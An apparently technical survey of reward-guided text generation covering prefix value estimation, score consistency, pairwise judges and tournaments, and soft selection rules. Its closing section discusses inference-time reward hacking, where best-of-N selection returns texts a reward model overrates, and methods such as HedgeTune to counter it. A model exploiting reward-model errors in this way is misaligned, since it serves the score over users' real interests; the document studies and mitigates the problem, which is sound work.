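A program can't list every ending of a prefix, so it has to estimate the prefix's value from samples. The direct method is to have the base model complete the prefix $K$ times. For mathematics problems, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to label the prefix from these completions. Soft estimation uses the share that are correct, which estimates the average reward. Hard estimation gives a 1 if any completion is correct, which is meant to estimate the best reachable reward but depends heavily on $K$. For example, a prefix whose completions are correct 10% of the time gets a hard label of 1 10% of the time with one completion and about 57% of the time with eight.

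Collecting either label takes a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues calculate that labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires generating 80 texts per problem. In their experiments, collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

A cheaper method samples one complete text and uses its final reward as the target for every one of its prefixes. This looks wrong, because a good opening gets a low target whenever the text goes astray later. But if $R$ is the final reward and the network predicts $v$ for a prefix, the expected squared error is

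$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-v)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(R)+\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-v\big)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when $v$ equals the average. For prefix A, predicting 5 gives an expected squared error of 25, predicting 6 gives 26, and predicting 10 gives 50. A network trained this way can learn averages without ever seeing two endings of the same prefix, provided it generalises well between similar prefixes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, use the same kind of target for right and wrong answers. They stress that this target only records whether one continuation succeeded and doesn't label each step as correct.

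Developers can also build the training target from the values one token later. The value of a prefix equals the average of those values, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the value of a finished text is its reward. Mudgal and colleagues train one of their scorers on this relation. That scorer can learn from texts that another model wrote, but training still requires the base model's probabilities.

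Nikulkov adds both kinds of target to ordinary training on pairs and uses the reward model's own final score as the reward to predict. With the largest model, accuracy on first halves rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed the same. Gains varied among smaller models. One with 8 billion parameters rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, another of the same size from 52.0% to 74.3%, and one with 1.7 billion only from 52.3% to 57.6%. Giving too much weight to predicting the final score can damage the reward model, and in one test it cut accuracy on full responses from 92.6% to 72.8%.

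These are large gains for a small change in training, but they may overstate the benefit for a search. The two responses in a preference dataset can differ visibly from the first sentence, while beams from one base model often start alike. Any errors in the final score also carry over to the prefix scores. Even exact values wouldn't make beam search reliable, which is one reason to let the score guide the choice without maximising it.

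Zhou, Wang and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards instead of a single average, for example by dividing the possible rewards into bins and predicting the probability of each. If the network predicts that A's completions score 0 or 10 with equal probability, we can calculate every row of the table above, at any temperature, which we couldn't do from the average of 5 alone.

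All these values except the best reachable reward depend on which model finishes the text. A strong base model may be able to complete a difficult proof from a first line that a weak one could not. A search also visits prefixes that the base model would rarely write by itself, and a value function trained only on the base model's texts may score them inaccurately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues address this by having the guided model write the opening and the base model finish the text. They add the results to the training data and repeat the process.

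Yuan and colleagues get prefix values without training on prefixes. They define reward as direct preference optimisation does, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a text and the original model's. The same quantity, computed over the tokens so far, is exactly the log-average-exponential of that reward over the original model's completions. Gao and colleagues object that training constrains only the total for each finished text, and that many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit equally well.

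The two claims are compatible because the prefix values would be right if the rewards were right for every possible finished text, but training covers only a few texts per prompt. When Gao and colleagues trained a small model directly on prefixes instead, its score on a test of finding errors in solution steps rose from 25.4 to 39.1. Its accuracy at choosing among finished solutions rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%, as expected if the prefix scores were the main weakness.

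### Training on prefixes of winners and losers

Rashid and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in 2024. They cut both responses in each preference pair to the same length and trained the reward model to score the winner's prefix above the loser's. With enough data, applying the logistic function to the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that a text starting with the first prefix beats a text starting with the second, for texts like those in the dataset.

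A follow-up by Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, proves that this scorer can rank the opening of the best possible text too low. Suppose the best text beats a rival, and the rival beats two weak texts that start with the same words as the best one. The shared opening then loses two of its three comparisons with the rival's opening, so the scorer ranks it lower. The ranking depends on how many weak texts with that opening are in the dataset.

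Rashid and colleagues prove the same about the average score. If one prefix leads to a score of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a 4, the averages are 0 and 4, although the best text starts with the first prefix. They conclude that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the base model, since the guidance is meant to improve that model. This is convincing only if the program can steer away from the −6 later, because if the base model finishes the text alone, the prefix that always leads to a 4 is the better choice.

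Their alternative trains the scorer towards the best reachable reward. It alternates ordinary training on finished pairs with a rule that a prefix should score as high as its best one-token extension:

$$V(y_{1:i}\mid x)=\max_{y_{i+1}}V(y_{1:i+1}\mid x)$$

Applying the rule repeatedly carries the score of the best finished text back to each of its prefixes. The network scores every possible next token in a single pass, which makes the maximum practical to compute. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix can score higher than a prefix of the best text.

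With real data, the maximum is riskier than an average because the highest of tens of thousands of noisy estimates is likely to be too high, and many of the tokens will never have followed a similar prefix in training. The best reachable reward is also hard to take literally. A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so after almost any opening it could apologise, start again and write an excellent answer. A useful version has to count only endings that the model is reasonably likely to write, so it again depends on the base model's probabilities.

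In tests on 100 Reddit posts to summarise, the new scorer achieved an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the 2024 method, 1.15 for the average-based method of Mudgal and colleagues, and 0.98 for the unguided base model. Generation took 5 minutes with the new scorer and about half an hour with the other two guided methods. On 50 dialogue prompts, the new scorer averaged 1.80 and the 2024 method 1.63, a smaller difference that is about the size of the standard errors. A separate reward model measured the results, which makes them less circular. But the new scorer differs from the others in architecture as well as in its target, so the gain can't be attributed solely to predicting the best reachable reward.

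### Score consistency and its theorem

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, start from a requirement on the scores themselves, which they call score consistency. If one finished text scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length:

$$r(x,y^1)\ge r(x,y^2)\;\Rightarrow\; r(x,y^1_{<t})\ge r(x,y^2_{<t})\quad\text{for every }t$$

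They prove that a search guided by such a reward model can find the text that the model scores highest, whether it chooses one token or a larger block at a time. The best text scores at least as high as every other text, so its first token scores at least as high as every other first token. The search picks that token, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

The proof assumes that the search picks the best text's token, but the definition allows other tokens to score equally high. In the example with A and B, A's good ending scores 10 and B's ending scores 6, so A must score at least as high as B. But B's ending also beats A's bad ending, which scores 0, so B must score at least as high as A. A and B must therefore tie, and a search that breaks the tie in favour of B ends with a text that scores 6 instead of 10.

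A consistent reward model can score one prefix above another only if every completion of the first beats every completion of the second. This almost never happens early in a text, because most openings can lead to both good and bad answers. A fully consistent model would therefore give tied scores where guidance would help a search most. Scoring each prefix by its best reachable reward isn't consistent, since it can rank prefix A above prefix B even when some of A's completions are worse than some of B's. But a search that follows these scores still reaches the best text if no other option ties with the top one, so consistency isn't necessary for the result that Xie and colleagues want.

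Hariri and colleagues call a check sound if a prefix that fails it can't lead to any acceptable text. For example, when a user asks for an answer without the letter u, a program can safely drop any prefix that contains one. A low learned score generally doesn't guarantee that a prefix can't lead to acceptable text.

### How consistent reward models are, and what training changes

Xie and colleagues measured consistency on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they checked whether a reward model scored the opening of the preferred response higher. It did so for only 57% of pairs when the openings were 5 tokens long and 60% when they were 50. They treat 100% as the ideal, but no scorer could reach that if the openings leave the outcome uncertain. For example, if prefixes A and B each receive one random completion and A's text wins half the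 time, any fixed ranking of the two is right only half the time. The measure also counts equal scores as failures, which lowers the result whenever two responses open with the same words.

Language models used in place of human judges did no better at predicting the winner. The opening they preferred belonged to the winning response less than 45% of the time when openings were 5 tokens long, and less than 65% of the time at 50 tokens. The judges could call identical openings a tie, which may explain why the 5-token figure is below half. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of openings at every length. The reward models seem to have been better at recognising an opening that reads well than at predicting which response would turn out better.

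Their training method, SP-PRM, tries to improve the prediction without losing the sense of what reads well. It has four steps:

1. Take a pair of finished responses and cut both at randomly chosen lengths, five times on average.
2. Have a reference reward model, trained on finished texts, score each pair of prefixes.
3. Discard the pair if the reference model doesn't score the winner's prefix higher.
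4. Train the new scorer on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those where the reference model sees a clear difference.

The weight is one divided by the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the reference model's predicted preference. A pair with a score gap of 3 counts about 3.6 times as much as a pair with a gap of 0.1. Apart from the reference model, the procedure is close to the 2024 method of Rashid and colleagues. Using the reference model means that training discards every case where an unpromising opening led to the better response, and a scorer that judges prefixes by what they will become needs to learn from those cases.

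Training changed consistency only modestly. The new scorers' choices matched the annotators' more than 55% of the time at 5 tokens and about 65% at 50. The dialogue results were better than these rates might suggest. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated guided text as good as or better than unguided text, for a base model with 3 billion parameters.

| Search method | Original reward model | SP-PRM | SP-PRM without the reference model |
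|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, as in *ARGS* | 56.33% | 57.00% | 46.00% |
| Beam search, one token at a time | 61.67% | 62.33% | 56.00% |
| Beam search in 30-token blocks | 68.00% | 74.33% | 64.67% |
| Best-of-16 | 69.00% | 67.00% | 64.33% |
| Best-of-64 | 71.67% | 77.67% | 67.00% |

The reference model clearly matters. Without it, the new scorer did worse than the original reward model under every method in the table, and some texts became repetitive. With it, blockwise beam search gained more than six points, but the token-level methods hardly changed. The percentages are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 prompts. With 300, a six-point gain is a little under two standard errors if the comparisons are independent.

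In best-of-64, the average reward fell from 3.26 to 3.04 while GPT-4's rating rose by six points. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, the reward also fell, from 3.50 to 3.24, and the rating rose from 70.33% to 75.00%. If the original reward model produced these averages, the fall is expected, because ordinary best-of-64 already returns the text that this model scores highest. The rise in GPT-4's rating then suggests that the highest-scoring text was often not the best one available.

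But this gain isn't evidence about how well the retrained model judges unfinished text, because best-of-64 scores only finished responses. The retrained model must have become a better judge of complete responses, perhaps by learning from the reference model. The reward figures are also hard to interpret. In the summarisation tests, the reward for best-of-64 rose slightly with the new scorer, from 0.82 to 0.88. If the original reward model measured both, only sampling noise should produce such a rise.

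Mathematics is a clearer test because the answers are right or wrong, although GPT-4 did the marking here too. A base model with 1 billion parameters solved 54.0% of a set of school problems without guidance. Blockwise beam search raised this to 57.5% with the original reward model and 61.0% with SP-PRM. Token-by-token guidance with the original reward model lowered it to 45.5%, so following its scores for unfinished solutions was worse than ignoring them. SP-PRM raised the token-by-token result to 52.5%, still slightly below the result without guidance.

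## The view that beams should be compared head to head

Under both views so far, each beam gets its own score, and the scores are then compared. A third view is that a model should read two beams together and pick the better one. Its supporters think this is easier than scoring because the model can look for where the two texts differ and decide which is right there, without needing an absolute scale.

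*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and language models often spot an error more easily when a wrong solution sits next to a correct one. *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds that scores can be arbitrary when solutions are judged separately. In one of its examples, a model that judged solutions one at a time gave scores of 0.0006 and 0.9999 to two correct solutions to a problem about a hexagon's perimeter, though both took the same steps to the same answer. The pairwise judge marked both as correct.

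Near-ties are another reason to compare beams head to head. *From What to Why* (2025), which describes a system for choosing chemical reaction conditions, prefers such comparisons to scores because scores are hard to calibrate across candidates and amplify noise when two candidates are close.

### How a pairwise judge works

An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of texts but scores each text separately. A pairwise judge receives the prompt and both texts in a single input. It is usually a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

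Judges that compare two texts give different kinds of verdicts. The judge that Liu and colleagues built labels each of two mathematical solutions correct or incorrect, so it can accept or reject both. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) is instructed to pick the better of two texts and not to declare a tie. A forced choice produces a winner even if both texts are terrible, so a win is no better evidence of absolute quality than a top score is.

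The methods also differ in whether and how they train the judge. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge 2.2 million pairs of solutions and kept the 1.3 million judgments that were right about both solutions. After removing those that broke the format rules, they had 432,000 examples for their own judge to imitate. *Reward Reasoning Model* instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the judge picks the better response and −1 when it doesn't, and leaves the judge to develop its own way of reasoning. Chen and colleagues do no training and ask the language models that wrote the candidates to compare them.

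### Asking in both orders

A judge may favour the text that comes first, or the one that comes second. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the texts the second time. Suppose that a judge's log-odds for A over B are 0.4 on merit, and that coming first adds 1 to a text's log-odds. With A first, the log-odds for A are 1.4 and the judge picks A 80% of the time. With B first, they are −0.6 and the judge picks A only 35% of the time. The first text is more likely to win in both orders, even though A is slightly better.

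A program that can read these probabilities can add the log-odds from the two orders, which cancels the position terms. The sum is 0.8, an average of 0.4 per order, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) uses this method for judges that compare images. The position terms cancel completely only if coming first helps A exactly as much as it helps B.

If the program receives only verdicts, it needs a rule for disagreements. *Open Rubric System* (2026) declares a winner when both orders agree and a tie otherwise. Chen and colleagues compare each pair several times, half in each order, and settle a tied vote at random. When verdicts disagree, *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) keeps the original one unless a separate check confirms the new winner. The check works out the answer first and then compares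 both texts with it.

Repeating the question in the same order is a poor substitute for swapping the order. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that when judges always took the most probable next token, two identical calls disagreed on fewer than 1% of pairs, so the second call repeated any position bias in the first.

### Turning verdicts into a winner

In the simplest format, the program shuffles the beams, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next beam until none remain. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) selects its best-of-N responses this way. To be selected, the first beam in the shuffled order has to win every comparison, while the last has to win only one.

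In a knockout, the program pairs the beams at random, drops the losers and pairs the winners again until one is left. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) adopted this format because comparing every pair takes too much computation when there are many candidates.

In a round robin, the program compares every beam with every other and returns the one with the most wins. Ties are easy to record because each beam can get half a point, whereas a knockout has to advance one of the two.

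Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn match results into one number per beam. A logistic function converts the gap between two ratings into a predicted chance of winning, as with Bradley-Terry scores. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. If a program instead fits Bradley-Terry ratings to all the results of a complete round robin at once, it ranks the beams in the same order as their win counts. Ratings are more useful when beams have met different opponents or played different numbers of matches.

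For eight beams, the costs are as follows.

| Format | Matches | Judge calls in both orders | Rounds played one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running champion | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Round robin, with win counts or Elo | 28 | 56 | 1 |

Scoring eight beams separately would take eight calls, each on a single text. With 64 beams, a knockout needs 63 matches and a round robin needs 2,016. Judges that write out their reasoning also use more compute per call, and *Reward Reasoning Model* allowed up to 8,192 tokens for each judgment in training. A partial round robin can reduce the number of matches. Chen and colleagues found that, with 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving once each had been compared with four or five others.

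Beam search needs to keep several beams, so a knockout suits it less well. A program can stop the knockout early, as *From What to Why* does when it cuts 5,000 candidates to 50, but strong beams may already have eliminated one another. If eight beams enter a random draw and the program keeps the last two, the second-best beam has a three-in-seven chance of landing in the same half as the best one and being eliminated, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

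### When preferences form a cycle

Scores always put beams in order, but head-to-head verdicts may not. Suppose a judge prefers whichever text is better on most of three qualities, and three beams rank like this:

| Beam | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If the beam that is better on most qualities wins each comparison, beam A can beat B on accuracy and clarity, B can beat C on accuracy and brevity, and C can beat A on clarity and brevity. No three scores can reproduce these results, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, also explains systematic cycles by the fact that different qualities decide different comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*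 (2026) uses this majority rule to decide its matches.

In a knockout between these three, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the beam that sits out the first match always wins. If C sits out, for example, A beats B and then loses to C. If the beams are instead compared in list order, with each new beam facing the current winner, the last beam wins for the same reason. A round robin at least exposes the problem, since each beam has one win.

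The strength of the preferences can break the tie. If the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%, then A wins 65% of its matches on average, C 50% and B 35%. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* breaks ties similarly, by adding up each candidate's log-odds against the others.

Whether a cycle is a fault depends on the task. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several studies that found cycles in people's choices, so a cycle in judgments of helpfulness may reflect a real preference that a single score would hide. If each text is either right or wrong, any cycle that contains both kinds includes at least one mistaken verdict, because a wrong text must beat a right one somewhere in it.

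Theorists often assume that cycles don't occur. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), a survey of learning from noisy comparisons, describes a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then the probability that A beats C must be at least as high as the probability of either of those wins. The guarantees the survey reports for running-champion and knockout methods rely on this condition, and the knockout guarantee also needs another. But a judge that meets the condition has a consistent ranking, which separate scores could represent too. The remaining argument for pairwise judging is then that comparisons are more accurate.

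### How well pairwise judges select

Liu and colleagues built their judge from a 7-billion-parameter language model and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Three language models wrote 16, 32 or 64 solutions to each problem. The knockout compares two solutions only if their final answers differ, and it stops when all the remaining solutions have the same final answer. The table shows average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

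| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 58.3% | 24.6% |
| Best process reward model | 66.3% | 28.1% |
| Best outcome reward model | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| Most common answer | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| Pairwise judge with knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

The judge beat majority voting clearly on MATH-500 but only narrowly on Olympiad Bench, where voting did better in two of the nine combinations. Its lead over scoring solutions separately was largest on hard problems. In the second-hardest quarter of MATH-500, with solutions from the largest language model, the judge selected a right answer 89% of the time, compared with 62% for both an outcome reward model and a process reward model.

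Some of this success may come from the knockout format. If 40 of 64 solutions share an answer, that answer can lose several comparisons and stay in the tournament, so the format favors common answers much as voting does.

Reading two texts together isn't enough by itself, either. An earlier pairwise model that gives scores without written reasoning averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, the lowest of all the selection methods. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reasoning judge, on the same problems and with the same compute, to check one solution at a time. It labelled 67.7% of MATH-500 solutions and 56.9% of Olympiad Bench solutions correctly, compared with 70.4% and 64.2% for the pairwise judge. But the pairwise judge had extra information, because its two solutions always had different answers, so at most one could be right. When selecting from 64 candidates for MATH-500, the pairwise judge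 reached 79.2%. Discarding the solutions that the single-solution judge rejected, and then taking the most common answer, reached 78.6%, or three fewer problems.

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports a similar test with eight solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset.

| Selection method | One judgment per match | Eight judgments per match |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, 7-billion-parameter judge | 88.2% | 88.7% |
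| Elo, 7-billion-parameter judge | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Knockout, 32-billion-parameter judge | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Elo, 32-billion-parameter judge | 90.3% | 90.5% |

Majority voting reached 86.8%, and process reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters reached 87.8% and 88.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.7%, and the larger pairwise judge closed about three quarters of the gap between majority voting and that score. In a knockout, the smaller pairwise judge needed eight judgments per match, or 56 per problem, to beat the larger process reward model. Elo always beat the knockout, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and it required four times as many matches.

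Much of these judges' strength comes from written reasoning. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, the smaller judge scored 90.0, while a version trained to answer without reasoning scored 79.5. Over the whole benchmark, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that scores texts separately got 94.3 and the larger judge got 91.2. But when both selected from 32 solutions to MATH problems, the reward model reached 56.3% and the judge 89.8%.

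### When a knockout is sure to work

Chen and colleagues prove that a knockout can become as reliable as we like if two conditions hold for a problem. The base model must write a correct solution with some probability $p_{\text{gen}}$ above zero. And for every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the judge must pick the correct one with probability at least $p_{\text{comp}}$, which must be above one half. With $N$ candidates and $K$ independent comparisons per match,

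$$P(\text{wrong answer})\le(1-p_{\text{gen}})^N+\lceil\log_2 N\rceil\,e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-0.5)^2}$$

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that a correct candidate loses in one of the rounds. With $p_{\text{gen}}=0.2$, $p_{\text{comp}}=0.7$ and 32 candidates, the first term is below 0.1%, but the second drops below 5% only with at least 58 comparisons per match. With four comparisons, the number used in most of their experiments, the second term is above 3, so the formula gives no guarantee.

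A second theorem covers a fixed number of comparisons. If a beam entering a round is correct with probability $p$, and a match between a correct and an incorrect beam goes the right way with probability at least $q$, then a survivor is correct with probability at least

$$p+(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

With $q=0.7$, the guarantee rises from 20% to 26%, 34% and 43% over the three rounds of an eight-beam knockout. At least one of the eight beams is correct 83% of the time, so the knockout could often choose a wrong beam when a correct one was available. With 64 beams, the guarantee reaches 72%.

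The condition on the judge is strong because it covers every pair. A single wrong answer that usually beats the correct ones violates it, and repeating the comparison then makes a correct answer less likely to win. If the judge picks the correct answer 40% of the time, a majority of three comparisons picks it 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumption "somewhat restricted and non-robust".

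They therefore also analyse a league, which returns the candidate with the highest average win rate. Given enough candidates and matches, it succeeds if the base model can generate a correct solution with a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. That solution can lose some individual matches, but a league can fail where a knockout would work. In two of their examples, the base model generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and only A is correct.

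| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A beats C | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B beats C | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average win rate of A | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average win rate of B | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Average win rate of C | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Busa-Fekete and colleagues call a candidate that is favoured against every rival a Condorcet winner, and the one with the best average a Borda winner. In the first example, A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because it nearly always beats the common answer C. In the second, A is the Borda winner even though it usually loses to B.

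On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of a mixture of two language models rose from 45% to 55% as the knockout grew to 64 candidates. On the questions that seemed to meet both conditions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. It stayed below 100% partly because the researchers could only estimate whether the judge met its condition.

### What counting wins guarantees

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) treat every text as either acceptable or unacceptable. They prove that if the judge always prefers an acceptable text to an unacceptable one, then any text with the most wins in a round robin is acceptable. If three of eight beams are acceptable, for example, each of them beats all five unacceptable beams and so has at least five wins. An unacceptable beam loses to all three acceptable ones, so it has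 at most four. The result holds however the judge ranks texts within each group, even if those verdicts form cycles.

Under the same assumption, a knockout also returns an acceptable text, because only another acceptable text can eliminate one. It needs seven matches instead of the round robin's 28. The argument for a round robin therefore depends on the judge making mistakes, and the proof doesn't cover that situation. If only one of the eight beams is acceptable, a single wrong verdict can keep it from finishing first.

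The full theorem of Hanneke and colleagues shows how accurate the judge must be for its guarantee to hold. Suppose the base model writes an acceptable text half the time and we want to succeed 95% of the time. Eight candidates are enough if the judge gets no more than about one mixed pair in 560 wrong. The larger judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* got about one in 18 wrong on MATH and one in three on GPQA. The proof counts any mistake among the 28 pairs as a failure, so a real tournament can succeed with a much less accurate judge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

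An average accuracy above 50% doesn't establish the condition for knockouts either. A judge that picks correctly on about two thirds of GPQA pairs could be right more often than not on every pair, or always right on two thirds of them and always wrong on the rest. More comparisons would help only in the first case. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that real judges do make some consistent errors. Comparing candidates reduced a judge's systematic error relative to scoring them separately, but some of it remained however much compute the judge used.

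## The view that the score should guide the choice without being maximised

The views so far disagree about how to judge beams, but under all of them the program returns the highest-ranked one. A fourth view is that a higher score should only make a beam more likely to be returned. Its supporters treat a learned score as evidence about quality, and they expect that evidence to be least reliable for the highest-scoring beams when there are many candidates.

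### Why errors gather at the top

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the base model's texts accurately, and the other 1% are bad texts that it scores above everything else. Best-of-4 returns one of these bad texts 4% of the time, best-of-16 15%, best-of-64 47% and best-of-256 92%. The reward model is equally accurate in all four searches, but a wider search is more likely to include at least one of the bad texts, which is then chosen because it scores highest.

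Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value. The curse alone doesn't justify a rule other than picking the top-scoring beam. In the earlier example where every score had the same bell-shaped error, the top beam's score was twice the best estimate of its true reward, and that beam was still the right choice. A less aggressive rule helps only if, somewhere near the top, higher scores no longer go with higher true rewards.

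### The penalised objective and the tilted distribution

The usual way to make restraint precise is to charge the selection rule for departing from the base model. Let $q$ be the distribution of the texts that a rule returns for prompt $x$, and $\pi$ the base model. The rule should maximise

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

As in the log-average-exponential, the temperature $\beta$ is the amount subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence from the base model, so a large $\beta$ keeps the output close to what the base model would write.

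To find the best $q$, write out the KL divergence and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This gives a proper distribution and a simpler objective:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

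The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every rule. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $q=\pi_\beta$, the tilted distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with pointing this out for language models in 2022, and traces the underlying result to information theory in the 1960s and 1970s.

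The base model from the earlier example can write only three texts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from worst score to best. If they score 0, 1 and 2, the tilted distribution at $\beta=1$ returns them 18%, 29% and 53% of the time. Best-of-4 returned them about 6%, 35% and 59% of the time, whatever their exact scores. If the best text scores only 1.1, the tilted percentages become 26%, 43% and 31%. The tilted distribution now returns the second-best text more often than the best one, because their scores are close and the base model writes the second-best more often.

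### Choosing by softmax

A program can't sum over every possible text to compute $Z$, so soft best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution from samples. The base model writes $n$ texts, and the program picks text $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

For the three beams that score 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, the choice works out as follows.

| Temperature $\beta$ | First beam | Second beam | Third beam | Average score |
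|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 79.7% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 1.95 |
| 1 | 63.0% | 31.3% | 5.7% | 1.74 |
| 5 | 40.2% | 34.9% | 24.9% | 1.26 |

When the temperature $\beta$ is near zero, the rule is best-of-N, and when it is very high, the scores have almost no effect. At $\beta=1$ the first beam is twice as likely to be chosen as the second, which matches the odds the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a comparison between them. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so $\beta$ has to suit the reward model's scale, as does the weight $w$ in a rule that adds the reward to the log-probability.

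*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the rule's output distribution and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as $n$ grows. With few candidates, the two distributions can differ greatly. If the base model writes one excellent text 1% of the time, and that text scores 5 while all others score 0, the tilted distribution at $\beta=1$ returns it 60% of the time. Ten candidates include it less than 10% of the time, so soft best-of-10 returns it less than 10% of the time.

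The same shortage of candidates limits how far the rule can move from the base model. An earlier limit depended only on $n$ and the range of the rewards. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) tightens it by also using the distribution of scores among the base model's texts. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling*, $\lambda$ is a temperature, but Khalaf and colleagues use it for the inverse, so a large $\lambda$ means gentle selection in the first paper and near-maximisation in the second.

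### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, $n$ and $\beta$. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, $\mu$. The program draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, samples that many texts and returns the one with the highest score. With $\mu=3$ it samples four texts on average, but 5% of the time it samples only one text and returns that text whatever its score.

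The derivation of the KL bound for best-of-N used the density of the highest of $n$ ranks, $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging it over the random $n$ gives

$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

This is close to the exponential function of $u$ that tilting by rank would produce. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model exceeds that of the rank-tilted distribution by at most 0.007 nats when both give the same average rank. A distribution tilted by raw scores instead of ranks can look quite different, for instance when a few texts score far above the rest.

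Ordinary best-of-N does almost as well on this measure. Best-of-4 has an average rank of 0.8 and a divergence of 0.636 nats, while the distribution tilted by rank reaches the same average at 0.617 nats. The more useful feature of Best-of-Poisson is therefore fine control, because $\mu$ can take any value while $N$ must be a whole number. Choosing how strongly to select is the harder problem.

Khalaf and colleagues address that with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of texts with both a reward-model score and a true reward. It converts the reward model's scores to ranks and looks for the strength of selection at which selecting slightly harder would no longer change the average true reward. For a distribution tilted by rank with strength $s$, so that its density is proportional to $e^{su}$, the rate of change has a simple form:

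$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^\star(u)\big]=\operatorname{Cov}\big(r^\star(u),u\big)$$

The right strength is where this covariance reaches zero. At that strength, a higher score no longer goes with a higher true reward among the texts the rule would return, so relying more on the score would not help. The search is easy because, under the paper's assumptions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the strength rises. That point can be a trough instead of a peak, so a user should check which one the algorithm has found.

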